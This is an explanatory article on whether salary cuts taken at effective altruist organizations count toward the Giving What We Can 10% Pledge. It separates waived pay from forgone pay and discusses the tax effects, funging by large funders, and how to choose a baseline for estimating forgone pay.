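# Counting a below-market salary at an effective altruist organization as a donation

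## Two kinds of pay cut, and which one the 10% Pledge counts

Effective altruism is a social movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and working time. Its main causes include global poverty, the welfare of farmed animals, and catastrophic risks such as pandemics and advanced AI. According to *Consider a giving pledge*, on the movement's introductory website, the movement began when a few dozen people met in a house and promised at least 10% of their income, for life, to highly effective charities. Kaufman (2023) observed in *Accounting for Foregone Pay* that the emphasis has shifted over time from donations toward careers.

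Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. In *AMA: 10 years of Earning To Give*, on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion board, a quantitative trader in London reported household donations of £1.5 million over a decade, just under half the household's income. Direct work means taking a job whose main value is the work itself, such as running a health charity or doing research on AI safety. It often pays less than the person could earn elsewhere, and some people who do it regard the difference as a gift.

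Whether they are right matters because of the 10% Pledge, a public commitment to give at least 10% of income to the organizations the pledger believes can use it most effectively. Giving What We Can launched the pledge in 2009 and, in *The 🔸10% Pledge*, listed 11,222 pledgers in 118 countries by September 2026. The commitment covers income over a whole working life and rests largely on trust. Wise (2017), in *Clarifying the Giving What We Can pledge*, defined income as gross salary in most cases, allowed some flexibility, and left it to members to keep to the spirit of the promise. A pledger who has taken a pay cut therefore has to work out whether the cut counts toward the 10%.

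### Forgone pay and waived pay

Suppose a programmer leaves a $200,000 job for one at a charity that offers $100,000, then asks the charity to pay only $90,000. The programmer now earns $110,000 less. Of that, $100,000 is forgone pay, the gap between this job and a different, better-paid one. The charity never offered that money and would not pay it if asked. The other $10,000 is waived pay, which is salary that the employer has agreed to pay for the current job but the employee chooses not to take. The employee can reverse that choice.

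People use the phrase "salary sacrifice" for both kinds of pay cut, and in some countries it also names a formal payroll arrangement. This loose usage has caused confusion. In an EA Forum discussion that began in November 2023, one participant believed that the pledge already gave credit for income sacrificed to do direct work, and others pointed out that it does not.

Giving What We Can does not count the $100,000 in salary that the programmer gave up. Its *How does working at a nonprofit or charity change my pledge?* says that the pledged amount "does not change depending on your workplace or occupation", and that its own staff who left better-paid jobs still donate in full. "Amount" must mean the percentage, the word Wise used for the same rule in 2017, because the dollar figure falls with the salary. The programmer owed $20,000 a year in the old job and owes $10,000 in the new one. Unpaid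 time doesn't count either. *Does volunteering count towards my giving pledge?* restricts the pledge to money that donors give themselves, because the spirit of the pledge is to give up part of one's income voluntarily.

Giving What We Can treats waived pay differently, though for some years pledgers learned this mostly by asking. In *Consider Earning Less*, Davies (2023) urged people in jobs funded by effective altruist donors to think about taking less pay, and suggested recording the cut as a donation. Jeff Kaufman replied that Giving What We Can had told him in 2022 that such a cut counts if it is voluntary and easily reversed. Luke Freeman, who led the organization from 2020 to 2024, confirmed this in the same thread. He and a few other staff had waived pay on their own initiative, and he thought any expectation from the employer would be a problem. The organization still budgeted every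 salary at the full amount set by its pay formula, partly so it could afford a replacement if someone left.

### Moore's two conditions

The fullest account of the rule dates from December 2024, when Grace Adams (2024) invited questions about the pledge on the EA Forum in *Ask Giving What We Can anything, all week*. A user named huw, who worked at a nonprofit in India on a salary that roughly covered expenses, asked whether pledging would mean drawing a higher salary or donating out of the existing one. Luke Moore, of the Giving What We Can team, replied on 17 December that waived pay can fit the spirit of the pledge if two conditions hold. Moore said this was guidance on interpreting the pledge, not a formal or final position.

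The first condition is that the pledger must think leaving the money with the employer does at least as much good as drawing it and donating it to any other nonprofit, after allowing for tax and other practicalities. An employee may not meet this condition even if the employer is the best place for them to work. Moore's example was GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty. It may be the highest-impact place to work for many of its employees, but they may still think that an extra dollar would do more good at Malaria Consortium. Those employees should draw the salary and donate it. An employer may also be a poor place to leave money if it is less short of funds than other charities, and Moore noted that giving to another organization can sometimes be better advocacy. The same condition applies to cash donations, since people who pledge to give cash also promise to give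 it where it will do the most good.

The second condition is that the employee would be paid the money for their current job if they had not explicitly declined it, and can start receiving it at any time. An employee meets this condition if a contract or the employer's internal accounts set the salary at X, the employee tells the employer to pay 90% of X, and the employer would return to paying X whenever the employee said so. A founder meets it if the co-founder, board and funders have approved a salary of X and the founder draws 90% of it. Someone who knowingly took a nonprofit job when a better-paid job was available elsewhere does not meet the condition. Neither does someone who is confident that the employer would have agreed to a higher salary but has never formally checked or arranged it.

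The programmer's pay cut counts toward the pledge as long as the charity keeps the $100,000 salary on its books. The waived $10,000 then covers the year's pledge exactly. A pay cut was less likely to count for huw, because the organization did not have much more in its budget for pay, and an employee cannot waive money the employer is unable to pay.

A participant in the 2023 discussion had already made much the same distinction using five cases. Choosing a lower-paid job for its impact does not count. A voluntary pre-tax gift to a qualifying organization, for example through payroll giving, does count. It also counts if the organization is the donor's employer and the donor gives by requesting in writing less pay than the contract provides. The last two cases rule out abuses of this third one. An employee cannot get the employer to pretend that it offered a higher salary and then claim the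 difference as a donation. An employee of GiveDirectly also cannot claim a waiver while believing that The Humane League, a farm animal charity, would make better use of the money.

The same commenter compared this to a restaurant bill. A diner owes a friend $20, then pays $100 for dinner for the two of them. The friend could pay $50 for half the meal and collect the $20, but it is simpler to pay $30. Either way the debt is settled, just as the programmer's $10,000 reaches the charity whether or not it passes through the programmer's bank account first. In a later reply, the commenter added that a diner who had said the meal was their treat would still owe the $20. Forgone pay resembles this second case. The treat is generous, but the friend owes nothing for the meal that could offset the $20, and the charity likewise never owed the programmer the other $100,000.

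### PabloAMC's objection

On 18 December, EA Forum user PabloAMC challenged the second condition in Adams's thread, arguing that the spirit of the pledge is to donate part of one's *possible* income. On this view, someone who has offers at $2X and takes an impactful job at $X is already donating close to $X. The programmer, with a possible income of $200,000, would have a pledge of $20,000, and the $100,000 gap would cover it five times over.

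PabloAMC's stronger point is that a pay cut can be a larger sacrifice when it can't be reversed. A person who changes fields may be able to get the $2X job this year and never again, in which case they lose more than $X. Moore's rule gives no credit for that sacrifice, even though it gives full credit for a pay cut the employee can undo with an email.

Other pledgers share the intuition. Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of neural networks, said in *Beyond the dichotomy* that people whose direct work pays significantly less than they would otherwise earn should consider the gap an implicit donation. Nanda added that salaries at AI companies are so high that this hardly applied in Nanda's own case. The interviewer, who works at Giving What We Can, partly sympathized but worried that this view could end the conversation too early, since someone who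 counts the pay cut as giving may never ask whether they can also afford to donate cash.

Moore answered PabloAMC within hours. Only salary that a person receives, or could immediately receive in the current role, enters the calculation, and the opportunity cost of a career choice stays out of it. Moore gave four reasons:

- It keeps the calculation clear and consistent across people in different situations.
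- It avoids complicated guesses about careers that never happened.
- It preserves the pledge as an active commitment to give from current income.
- It protects the effects of regular giving on the giver's own habits and on other people.

PabloAMC accepted that the alternative would be much messier to track, while maintaining that the spirit of the pledge pointed the other way.

If the pledge applied to possible income, as PabloAMC reads it, people who earn less than they could for reasons unconnected with doing good would also owe more. A programmer who turns down $200,000 for an easy $100,000 job near the beach would owe $20,000, and the forgone salary wouldn't count toward it. Avoiding that result would mean using the higher income only for people who chose their jobs for impact and then crediting them with the difference, which requires judging motives as well as salaries. The wording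 that Wise quoted in 2017, "at least ten percent of what I earn", fits Moore's reading more easily.

### Is the line principled?

The hardest case for Moore's rule involves two people in the same job. Both think the charity would pay $100,000, and both end up earning $90,000. The first asks for $100,000, gets the offer in writing, and then declines a tenth of it. The second sees no point in doing this and accepts $90,000. The charity's finances and the employee's income are the same in both cases, but under the rule the first has met the pledge for the year, while the second has given nothing and owes $9,000.

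The two cases differ in substance. The first employee has a claim on the $10,000 and chooses every month to leave it with the charity, which has set the money aside if it budgets the way Freeman described. The second has only a belief, which could be wrong, about what the employer would have said. But if that belief is correct and well founded, the cases differ only by a conversation and a line in the accounts, and the rule serves just to document that the employee gave up the money.

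Giving What We Can has more or less conceded this. Wise wrote that a plan covering every consideration in a person's life "would be more equitable" but would read like a tax code, and that being able to explain the pledge briefly was very valuable. Two of Moore's four reasons also concern ease of calculation. But the organization doesn't insist on precision everywhere. On the day of their exchange about pay cuts, Moore also told PabloAMC that in a couple with one earner and fully shared finances, each partner could reasonably count half the household income as their own. The couple only has to divide a known income, while someone counting a pay cut has to estimate the salary of a job they didn't take, and they gain from a high estimate.

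The distinction between forgone and waived pay therefore rests on the principle that people can give away only what they could have taken. The requirement to have asked is mostly evidence that the principle applies. It also creates an awkward incentive for an employee who would have accepted $90,000 to negotiate for $100,000 and hand the rest back. This differs from the inflated salary in the five-case list, provided the charity would really pay the $100,000. If the charity agreed to that figure only because it expected never to pay it, the waived $10,000 is not a real donation, though nobody could tell this from the contract.

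Some people hold themselves to a stricter standard. In *Voluntary Salary Reduction*, Kaufman (2025) described asking a nonprofit employer for a pay cut of $15,000 a year, about 10%. Kaufman counted neither this cut nor the larger one from leaving Google toward a personal goal of donating half of income. One reader questioned treating the two cuts alike, because a waiver starts from a known salary, while estimating forgone pay involves a lot of guesswork.

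### Options for a founder on a low salary

None of this helps founders whose organizations could not pay them more. Moore suggested that they could take the pledge and give less at first. *5 things you've got wrong about the Giving What We Can Pledge* explains that, contrary to a common belief, the pledge does not require 10% every year. A founder who earns $30,000 for three years and gives nothing falls $9,000 behind, and can make that up by giving 13% for three years on a later salary of $100,000. Moore recommended this only to people confident of reaching 10% over a lifetime, since a growing backlog can become daunting. Pledgers can also give more first and less later. Wise and Kaufman, who are married, had given more than they pledged for years, and in *Still donating half* Wise recalled that Giving What We Can agreed they could drop below their pledged 30% for a while. PabloAMC proposed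 a formal pause for people in direct work, then withdrew the idea because the lifetime terms already allow pauses and pausing might lead some pledgers to drift away from the pledge.

A founder who is unsure about a lifetime commitment can take a Trial Pledge, which Moore describes as giving between 1% and 10% of income for six months to five years. Katz (2025), in *Why I donate*, chose to give 1% for five years and 10% after that, reasoning that giving 10% of a low income can use up everything a person would otherwise save.

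A pledger can also resign. Giving What We Can's *How permanent is a giving pledge?* gives two acceptable reasons, extreme hardship and finding a way to do more good. Its example of the second is a pledger who wants to found a nonprofit that will take all their money. Resigning is reasonable in that case if the nonprofit would do significantly more good than the donations, the founder cannot do both, and the founder could not make up the missed donations within a couple of years. According to Giving What We Can's *How can I resign or unpledge for my pledge?*, pledgers resign by submitting a form, and their names are then removed from the public list. Former members can rejoin.

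## Waived pay compared with a cash donation

Moore's first condition depends on whether money does more good left with the employer or donated elsewhere. Tax affects this comparison because an employer keeps all of the pay that a worker waives, while a worker who draws the same pay to donate it usually loses some of it to tax first.

### Kaufman's example

*Passing Up Pay* (Kaufman, 2022) calculates the difference between waiving pay and donating cash for a US household. Kaufman had just left earning to give for direct work, and considered both that work and the work of Kaufman's partner, Wise, good enough to fund. In the example, the couple's employers would pay them $300,000 in total, and they want to give half.

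| | Draw pay and donate | Waive pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $300,000 | $130,000 |
| Donations | $150,000 | $0 |
| Taxes the couple pay | $51,000 | $31,000 |
| Left for the family | $99,000 | $99,000 |
| Taxes the employers pay | $22,000 | $9,000 |
| Total cost to the employers | $322,000 | $139,000 |

The family has $99,000 either way, but waiving pay cuts the total tax from $73,000 to $40,000. Pay drops by $170,000, which is more than the $150,000 donation, because the couple no longer owe $20,000 in tax on the money they would have given away. The employers also save $13,000 in their own taxes, so they end up $183,000 better off. That is $33,000 more than charities would have received from the donation, and the difference equals the total tax saving.

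The saving exists because the US charitable deduction reduces only one of the taxes on a salary. Donors who itemize (list their deductible expenses instead of taking a flat standard deduction) can subtract gifts from the income on which they owe federal income tax. Social Security tax (12.4%) and Medicare tax (2.9%) still apply to the full salary. Employer and employee each pay half of these taxes, and charities generally have to pay the employer's half. In 2022 Massachusetts, where the couple lived, also charged its 5% income tax on pay before donations. The three rates add up to 20.3%, or about $34,500 on $170,000 of pay, which accounts for roughly the whole saving.

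The saving would be smaller today. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Appendix A Recent Law Changes Affecting Tax Expenditures*, the state has allowed a charitable deduction since the 2023 tax year, after suspending it for two decades. At a 5% tax rate, deducting $150,000 is worth $7,500, which would reduce the $33,000 saving to about $25,000. Social Security tax also stops at an annual earnings ceiling, so someone who waives pay above it saves less.

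### The 2026 changes to the US deduction

The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026) describes how a 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, changed the federal deduction from 2026. Itemizers can now deduct only the part of their giving above 0.5% of income, so a couple with an income of $300,000 can't deduct their first $1,500 of donations. Donors in the top bracket, who pay 37%, save at most 35 cents in tax per dollar given. Both changes make waiving pay slightly more attractive relative to donating. The law also made permanent a ceiling of 60% of income on deductions for cash gifts to public charities. Waived pay has no such ceiling, though donors can carry any excess forward for up to five years.

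Another change favors donating, because people who take the standard deduction can now also deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts, or $2,000 for a couple filing jointly. This change affects far more people. *Changes to Charitable Giving Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (Kraschel and York, 2025) projected that nearly 86% of taxpayers would take the standard deduction in 2026.

The programmer from the previous section, on $100,000 at a charity, probably takes the standard deduction, because a $10,000 gift is smaller than the $15,750 that a single person could deduct in 2025. Suppose the programmer pays federal income tax at 22% and lives in a state with no income tax. Waiving $10,000 saves the charity $10,765, including its payroll tax. If the programmer draws the $10,000 instead, they pay $765 in payroll tax and $1,980 in income tax, which is 22% of the $9,000 that the new deduction doesn't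 cover. They can then donate the remaining $7,255 and have the same take-home pay as with the waiver. Tax takes 33% of the $10,765 the charity spends, compared with 35% without the new deduction. Kaufman's couple, who itemize, lose 18% on the same measure ($33,000 out of $183,000).

### Germany and the UK

Other countries' rules leave a similar gap. In July 2023 Patrick Gruban replied to Davies that in Germany a donor can deduct gifts only up to 20% of salary. Gruban had just cut their own pay until the end of the year and expected this to contribute a mid-four-figure sum more than donating would, because it saved social security contributions. A German who gives 10% of salary is under the cap, so waiving pay instead would save only those contributions. For someone who gives 40%, it would also save income tax on the half of the gift that exceeds the cap.

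In the UK, a charity can use Gift Aid to reclaim the basic-rate income tax a donor has paid on a gift, but not National Insurance, the payroll tax. Commenters on *Should effective altruism have a norm against donating to employers?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2016) estimated the effect using that year's National Insurance rates of 12% for employees and 13.8% for employers. At those rates, an employer spent £113.80 to pay someone an extra £100. A basic-rate taxpayer kept £68 of that after income tax and National Insurance, and Gift Aid turned a £68 gift into £85. The employer would have gained 34% more from a waiver than another charity would have received from the gift. One commenter estimated 29%, which leaves out the income tax employees pay on the part of their pay that goes to National Insurance. The rates have changed since, but Gift Aid still doesn't refund National Insurance.

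Another commenter asked about Gift Aid, which can't outweigh the National Insurance saving because it only returns income tax that someone who waives the pay never owes.

### Why the waiver has to come first

An employee who wants the US tax saving should waive the pay before earning it. Under a doctrine called constructive receipt, US law taxes people on money they could have taken but didn't. An employee who has earned a month's salary and then tells the employer to keep it may therefore owe tax on it.

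It is less clear exactly when waived pay is taxable. The US tax authority, the IRS (2010), accepted an arrangement in which government employees waived part of their monthly salary by a deadline before payday and could not revoke the waiver or claim the money later. That ruling applies only to the employer that asked for it. Church Law & Tax's *Foregoing a Full Salary and Clergy Taxes* describes a 1942 case in which a company president refused about $1.5 million in pay and suggested the company use it for a worthwhile purpose. The court found no tax due because the president had neither received the money nor directed where it went. Other courts have taxed refused salaries, depending on the facts. Waiving the pay before the work starts avoids most disputes over whether it is taxable.

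This is slightly at odds with Moore's second condition, that the employee be able to start taking the money at any time. The natural way to satisfy both is to make the waiver final for each month as it arrives and reversible only for future months.

Under the same doctrine, an employee can't get the saving and also choose the charity. In *Rev. Rul. 58-495* (1958), workers in one industry gave up an hour's pay a day for five days, and their employers sent the money to a charity. The IRS treated the money as the workers' taxable wages even though they never received it. Unpaid work done directly for a charity doesn't count as income, but pay that an employer redirects at the worker's request does. In the comments on *Passing Up Pay*, David Reinstein suggested that employers could set aside part of a salary in a fund that the employee directs. Kaufman expected tax problems if employees could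 choose how much of their pay went into the fund, though an employer can safely give every employee a fixed sum to direct.

### When another charity does more good

An employee who waives pay gives more money than one who takes the pay and donates it, but can't choose where it goes. If tax takes a share *t* of pay that is then donated, a dollar of waived pay leaves the employer with a full dollar, while a dollar paid out gives another charity only 1 − *t* dollars. Donating to the other charity does more good only if that charity does more than 1/(1 − *t*) times as much good per dollar as the employer.

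The threshold is 1.22 for Kaufman's couple and 1.48 for the programmer. On the EA Forum in July 2023, a user named Jason estimated the loss for US donors at about 20% to 42%, which gives thresholds of 1.25 and 1.72. The 20% figure covers payroll and state taxes for a donor who itemizes, and the 42% figure adds federal income tax at 22% for a donor who doesn't.

Jason was answering another user, harfe, who had objected to the list of drawbacks in Davies's post because it left out the option of keeping the higher salary and donating the difference to a more cost-effective organization. Harfe expected that most people in effective altruism do not work for the organization where an extra dollar would do the most good. If cost-effectiveness follows a power law, meaning that a few organizations are many times better than the rest, an employee could quite possibly find one more than twice as good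 as their employer, which would exceed every threshold above.

Jason replied that this depends on how well the big funders allocate their money. If they move it to wherever it is most useful, an extra dollar should do about as much good at one organization they fund as at another, so the tax saving determines which option is better. An employee who wants to give elsewhere has to believe that the funders have made "at least a moderate miss".

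This is a good answer for an employee who shares the funders' values and has no special information, but it is weaker for one who disagrees with them about causes. For example, a researcher at a pandemic charity may think farmed animals get far too little money, and a funder's skill in choosing among pandemic charities is no reason for that researcher to change their mind.

Cotton-Barratt had used a similar premise to reach the opposite conclusion. If the best organizations are about equally good at the margin, employees lose little by giving to one they don't work for, and they avoid some bias. People like to think well of their workplace, and colleagues approve of gifts to it. Cotton-Barratt favored discouraging gifts to one's own employer except at very small or new organizations, where an insider may know much more than any outside donor. If *t* is 20%, an employee should give elsewhere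 when another charity is more than 1.25 times as good as the employer, but an employee who overrates the employer by a third would do so only above 1.67 times. Still, the premise that the organizations are about equally good doesn't quite support Cotton-Barratt's conclusion, because an employee who gives elsewhere still pays the tax.

Robert Wiblin, who dissented in the same post, thought that people work for their employer and give to it for the same reason, because they believe in what it does. One commenter objected that the best place to work isn't necessarily the best place to give, and Moore later made the same objection.

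### Funging

The employer may not keep the waived pay if a large funder covers most of its budget. Suppose the programmer waives $10,000 and the charity's budget shows that it now needs $10,000 less. The funder, which would have paid the programmer's full salary, funges the gift by making a smaller grant and spending the savings on its other grantees. If an employee waives pay of *W* and the funder cuts its grant by a fraction *f* of *W*, the employer keeps (1 − *f*)*W* and the funder's other grantees gain *fW*.

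| Fraction *f* | Employer keeps | Funder's other grants gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 | $0 | $10,000 |

At *f* = 1 the programmer has in effect given $10,000 to the funder to spend as it likes. Whether that is a problem depends on what the programmer thinks of the funder. Wiblin saw it as an advantage because it lets bigger donors decide where the last dollar goes. Kaufman was also comfortable with it because he generally liked how the likely funders of his and Wise's work spent their money.

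In the comments, Benjamin Stewart worried about devoting both a career and all of one's donations to a single cause, such as pandemic prevention. Kaufman replied that funging provides some diversification because the funders involved support several causes. Stewart then pointed out that a funder may redirect the freed money only within the same cause. Even if the funder spreads it across causes, someone who already works full-time on one cause may want their donations to favor the others more than the funder does.

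Cash gifts face the same problem, because a funder can cut its grant as easily when a charity receives $10,000 from the public as when its wage bill falls. Jason made this point in the second part of his reply to harfe. Suppose another charity does twice as much good per dollar as the employer, the funder's other grants do about as much as the employer, and *t* is 20%. The programmer can waive $10,000, or draw it and donate $8,000, which does as much good as $16,000 would at the employer. If a funder then cuts its grant to the better charity by the full $8,000, the gift does only $8,000 worth of good, and the waiver would have been better. The two options are equal when the funder cuts its grant by three-quarters of the cash gift.

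If the funder doesn't cut its grant, the value of waiving pay depends on how the employer spends the surplus. A forum user named frib compared waiving pay with donating directly to the employer's funder. The waiver avoids tax, but the employer might spend the extra money on projects that the funder would have turned down. With *t* at 20%, an employee who takes $10,000 in salary and donates what is left after tax gives the funder $8,000. If the employee waives the $10,000 instead, and the employer spends it all on something only 60% as good as the funder's usual grants, the waiver does as much good as giving the funder $6,000, so the donation does more.

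Kaufman warned that an employer may be willing to pay the full salary at first but later stop being willing, without anyone noticing, because money that nobody has to spend doesn't feel quite real. The employee would then be waiving pay that no longer exists. Freeman's practice of budgeting salaries in full at Giving What We Can guards against this. Freeman also wanted the organization's cost-effectiveness estimates to count waived pay as income and the full salary as a cost, which would let donors see the full cost of the work.

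Unlike an ordinary donation, waived pay is also tied to one person. In the Davies thread, Jason compared it to a grant that the organization can use only to employ that person. An organization short of money might keep someone on half pay and lay off a somewhat more productive colleague on full pay, though a lower wage bill also means it needs fewer layoffs.

Peter Hartree stopped waiving pay at a well-funded effective altruist organization, writing under *Passing Up Pay* in July 2022 that fungibility was the main worry. Hartree switched mostly to giving early money and encouragement to individuals whom other funders might miss. This made sense as a way to keep *f* low, but it had become less useful as other funders grew. The FTX Future Fund, for example, had started giving individuals their own budgets for making grants. Hartree carried on, guessing that at least a third of the value came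 from the encouragement. The Future Fund collapsed a few months later along with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, so the gap Hartree had been filling probably widened again.

### Lenders, reporters and future employers

A donor to a US charity gets a receipt, while someone who waives pay has at best a letter from the employer. Kaufman gave two cases in which that might not be enough. A mortgage lender cares about what an applicant has earned, not what they could have earned. A reporter who checks the finances of a couple known for giving away half their income might find no donations and report that. Kaufman and Wise often served as public examples of giving, so this mattered more for them than it would for most people.

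Ian Turner added that future employers may base an offer on past pay. Kaufman doubted that this would matter for someone returning to the technology industry, because any nonprofit salary looks low there. He also counted 15 states that bar private employers from requiring a salary history. Jason thought the risk was more serious for people who begin their careers at nonprofits, because a later employer may take their salary as a sign of how much responsibility they had.

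Waiving pay also makes raises confusing. In Kaufman's example, an employee who could earn $100,000 takes $75,000, then later thinks the job should pay $120,000, of which they would take $90,000. They have to negotiate for this $15,000 raise when they could already get $25,000 more by ending the waiver. Ending it may also be uncomfortable, since colleagues could see it as disloyal.

Lower pay also means lower Social Security benefits in retirement. Kaufman calculated that investing about $2,800 a year from age 22, at 6% above inflation, would produce the same retirement income as paying $19,000 a year in Social Security tax. That is reassuring only for people who invest the money and earn that return. Despite these drawbacks, Kaufman concluded that waiving pay made sense for most people who would otherwise donate to their employer or to an organization with the same funders, though he was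 less sure about his own family.

### Kaufman's course from 2025 to 2026

Kaufman took a 10% pay cut in January 2025 and, according to later notes on *Voluntary Salary Reduction*, raised it to $135,000 a year in August 2025, partly because of a higher salary and partly because Wise's employer had stopped allowing such reductions. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (Kaufman, 2026) gives the new rate as 75%, which implies a full salary of about $180,000 and pay of about $45,000. The notes also record that Kaufman stopped waiving pay from March 2026, to have more freedom to choose where the money went.

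Kaufman lists $61,000 in waived pay for 2025 and $22,500 for the first two months of 2026 in *Donations*, the couple's public ledger. All of it went to SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit where Kaufman works. The couple's 2025 donation total of $142,484, or 81% of their income, excludes the waived pay and the $29,200 they gave to political candidates that autumn and winter.

Political gifts like those are one possible use for the extra freedom. When *Passing Up Pay* appeared in 2022, a commenter named Daniel_Eth said they would rather take the full salary and use it for small political donations, which large donors can't replace because of campaign finance law. In June 2026, Kaufman decided to make political gifts the household's main form of giving, for much the same reason (*Coming Around To Political Donations*, Kaufman 2026). Rich donors face the same limits per candidate as everyone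 else, and charitable money, including the large sums already in donor-advised funds, can't legally go to candidates.

A funder that can't give to a candidate has no grant to cut when someone else gives, so *f* is close to zero. But the tax cost is high because political gifts aren't deductible. For a donor in the 22% bracket who also pays state tax, *t* is near the top of Jason's range, so each dollar given to a candidate has to do about 1.7 times as much good as one more dollar at SecureBio.

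## How much an underpaid employee has given

A charity's accounts can show how much pay an employee has waived, but not how much the employee has forgone by not taking a better-paid job elsewhere. The forgone amount depends on which other job is used for comparison, and there is usually more than one possibility.

### Choosing a baseline

The programmer's forgone pay depends on which salary is compared with the charity's $100,000. The obvious comparison is the $200,000 job the programmer left, which gives $100,000 a year. But suppose the programmer could have gone into finance after university and would now be earning $400,000, and that ordinary companies pay $120,000 for work much like the charity's. The forgone pay would then be $300,000 a year compared with finance, or $20,000 compared with similar work.

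| Baseline | Salary | Forgone pay | Share given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best offer in hand | $200,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| Highest-paying career available | $400,000 | $300,000 | 75% |
| Usual wage for the same work | $120,000 | $20,000 | 17% |

A competing job offer is the easiest baseline to document, but offers expire, and a person who never applies for other jobs has none. What someone would have earned in their highest-paying career is mostly guesswork, and it counts money the person might have turned down anyway, for example because they hate finance. Christoph Hartmann, who argued in an EA Forum post on 16 May 2026 that salary sacrifices are donations, prefers the usual wage at companies with a culture like the charity's, and thinks a rough estimate is better than none. Under frib's question about waiving pay, a researcher described a planned study that would compare nonprofit CEOs'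 pay with their expected earnings, and called the shortfall a "labor donation".

These choices can produce very high estimates. One EA Forum user first claimed to donate 98% to 99% in effect, because the work was worth 50 to 100 times the salary. Someone replied that even a completely selfish person couldn't collect that value as pay, so the right comparison was the highest salary the user could get. The user then lowered the estimate to about 94%, which still implies an alternative salary about 17 times the current one.

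### Anna and Belinda

The choice of baseline also matters in an argument from around 2025. It began when Parra asked, in *Alfredo Parra's quick takes*, whether people in effective altruism who earn very well in AI are less likely to donate. Nobody in the thread had data. One commenter replied that many of these people take pay cuts instead, and understandably feel no need to give more.

Cullen, a lawyer who works on AI policy, agreed that waived pay should count as giving. Cullen called forgone pay a "shadow donation," but thought that people who forgo pay, including Cullen, should still donate as much as others in the same material circumstances.

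Anna and Belinda are twins who graduate with identical grades and skills. Anna goes straight to an AI safety organization, Safety Org, for $75,000 a year. Belinda earns $1 million a year at a company called OpenMind, where her work neither helps nor harms safety. After three years Belinda joins Safety Org, where both twins now earn $100,000 and do equally good work. Belinda could have kept earning $1 million a year indefinitely, while Anna's skills have become too specialized for her to earn much more elsewhere. Anna donates 3% of her salary, which she understands to be average for her income. Belinda donates nothing, because she thinks she already gives Safety Org $900,000 a year in labor.

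Cullen doesn't think there is a fact of the matter about which twin is more altruistic, but concludes on practical grounds that the movement will be healthier and more credible if people think like Anna. Cash donations are concrete and measurable, and they give organizations a wider range of funders. Cullen still regards forgone pay as a genuine sacrifice and wants the movement to celebrate people like Belinda. Elsewhere in the thread, Cullen adds that people with better outside options have a reason to give more, because they are more financially secure than others on the same salary.

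One reply pointed out that the twins have equal ability, so Anna's alternative may also have been $1 million a year. If so, Anna gave up about $2.7 million in pay during the three years before Belinda arrived, while Belinda gave up nothing. Anna has sacrificed more than her sister if the baseline is the best career open to them at graduation, but nothing if it is her best current offer, because she spent those years becoming good at safety work. The reply probably weakens Belinda's reasoning more than Cullen's, since Belinda gets her $900,000 only by using the baseline that ignores what Anna gave up.

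Another reply defended Belinda's attitude as healthy. Burnout and overwork are common in effective altruism, and people who believe they have already given enough can set a firm boundary with the movement. That is a fair reason for Belinda to give nothing beyond her work if she wants to, but she could set the same boundary without valuing her contribution at $900,000.

The reply that is hardest for Cullen to answer added a triplet, Charlotte, who also earns $1 million but can't or doesn't want to switch to safety work. If Charlotte gives 3%, as Anna does, she keeps $970,000. If Belinda gives 3%, she keeps $97,000, after moving to a job that may well do more good than Charlotte's donations. Anyone who thinks Belinda should give something has to expect Charlotte to give much more.

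A participant in the thread made the same point more generally, using the example of a finance worker who earns $10 million a year. The participant thought this person should donate a large share but was reluctant to demand more than 99%, which leaves at least $100,000 to live on. If the same person moves to a $100,000 job in AI safety because it does more good, asking them to donate part of that salary lowers the amount they may keep only because they chose the more useful job. Someone else compared this to a worker who earns 200 apples a year, drops to half time, and spends the freed hours growing 100 pears for charity. Few people would expect this worker to give away as many apples as someone who works full time for 100 apples and grows no pears.

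Others in the thread thought this went too far. They argued that people don't choose to be clever enough for machine learning, and that letting Belinda off would excuse her from giving because she is luckier than a colleague with no other offers. One commenter wanted to give some weight to both the comparison with the high earner and the comparison with the colleague. Another argument in the thread supports partial credit. If one worker earns 100 doing meaningful work with pleasant colleagues, an equally able worker earns 200 in a miserable job, and the first would have paid 30 for the better conditions, then only 70 of the 100 difference in pay is a sacrifice.

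Partial credit fairly describes what a worker has lost, but the employer does not necessarily gain that amount. Safety Org, for example, never receives the $900,000 that Belinda loses.

### What the employer gains

What the employer gains depends on whom it would have hired otherwise. Suppose the programmer's work is worth $250,000 a year to the charity, meaning that the charity would be equally happy with that much in extra donations. The programmer's contribution is then the saving on pay plus the difference in the quality of the work:

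contribution = (next candidate's pay − programmer's pay) + (value of programmer's work − value of next candidate's work)

| Next candidate | Saving on pay | Difference in quality | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts $100,000, work worth $250,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Accepts $100,000, work worth $210,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Wants $130,000, work worth $210,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |
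| Nobody suitable, post stays empty | −$100,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 |

The programmer gives up $100,000 in every row. If the old job had paid $400,000, the sacrifice would triple and the last column would stay the same. If the next candidate would have taken the same low wage, the charity saves nothing, and the programmer contributes only by being better at the job than that candidate.

A full account would also include the effects on the programmer's donations and on the other candidate. In the second row, the programmer donates $10,000 less a year, giving 10% of $100,000 instead of 10% of $200,000. The candidate who didn't get the job may do useful work elsewhere, worth perhaps $25,000 more than what would have happened there without them. The total gain is then $40,000 − $10,000 + $25,000, or $55,000.

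Waiving pay avoids most of this. Once the programmer has the job at $100,000, waiving $10,000 saves the charity $10,000, whatever the next candidate would have accepted. The exception is a waiver that makes the employee more likely to leave. Davies gave this as one reason for people to keep their full salary if they are much better than the next-best candidate and less likely to stay in high-impact work on lower pay.

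### Hartmann's €3,000 life

Hartmann considers replaceability too contested and too hard to estimate, and instead splits the impact according to what each person contributes. His post, *Salary Sacrifices Are Donations. Let's Treat Them as Such.*, uses "salary sacrifice" to mean forgone pay. In its main example, the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, saves a life with €3,000 of donations. If its employees gave up €100 in pay in the process, Hartmann credits them with 100/3,000 of the life, or about 3%, and the donors with the other 97%.

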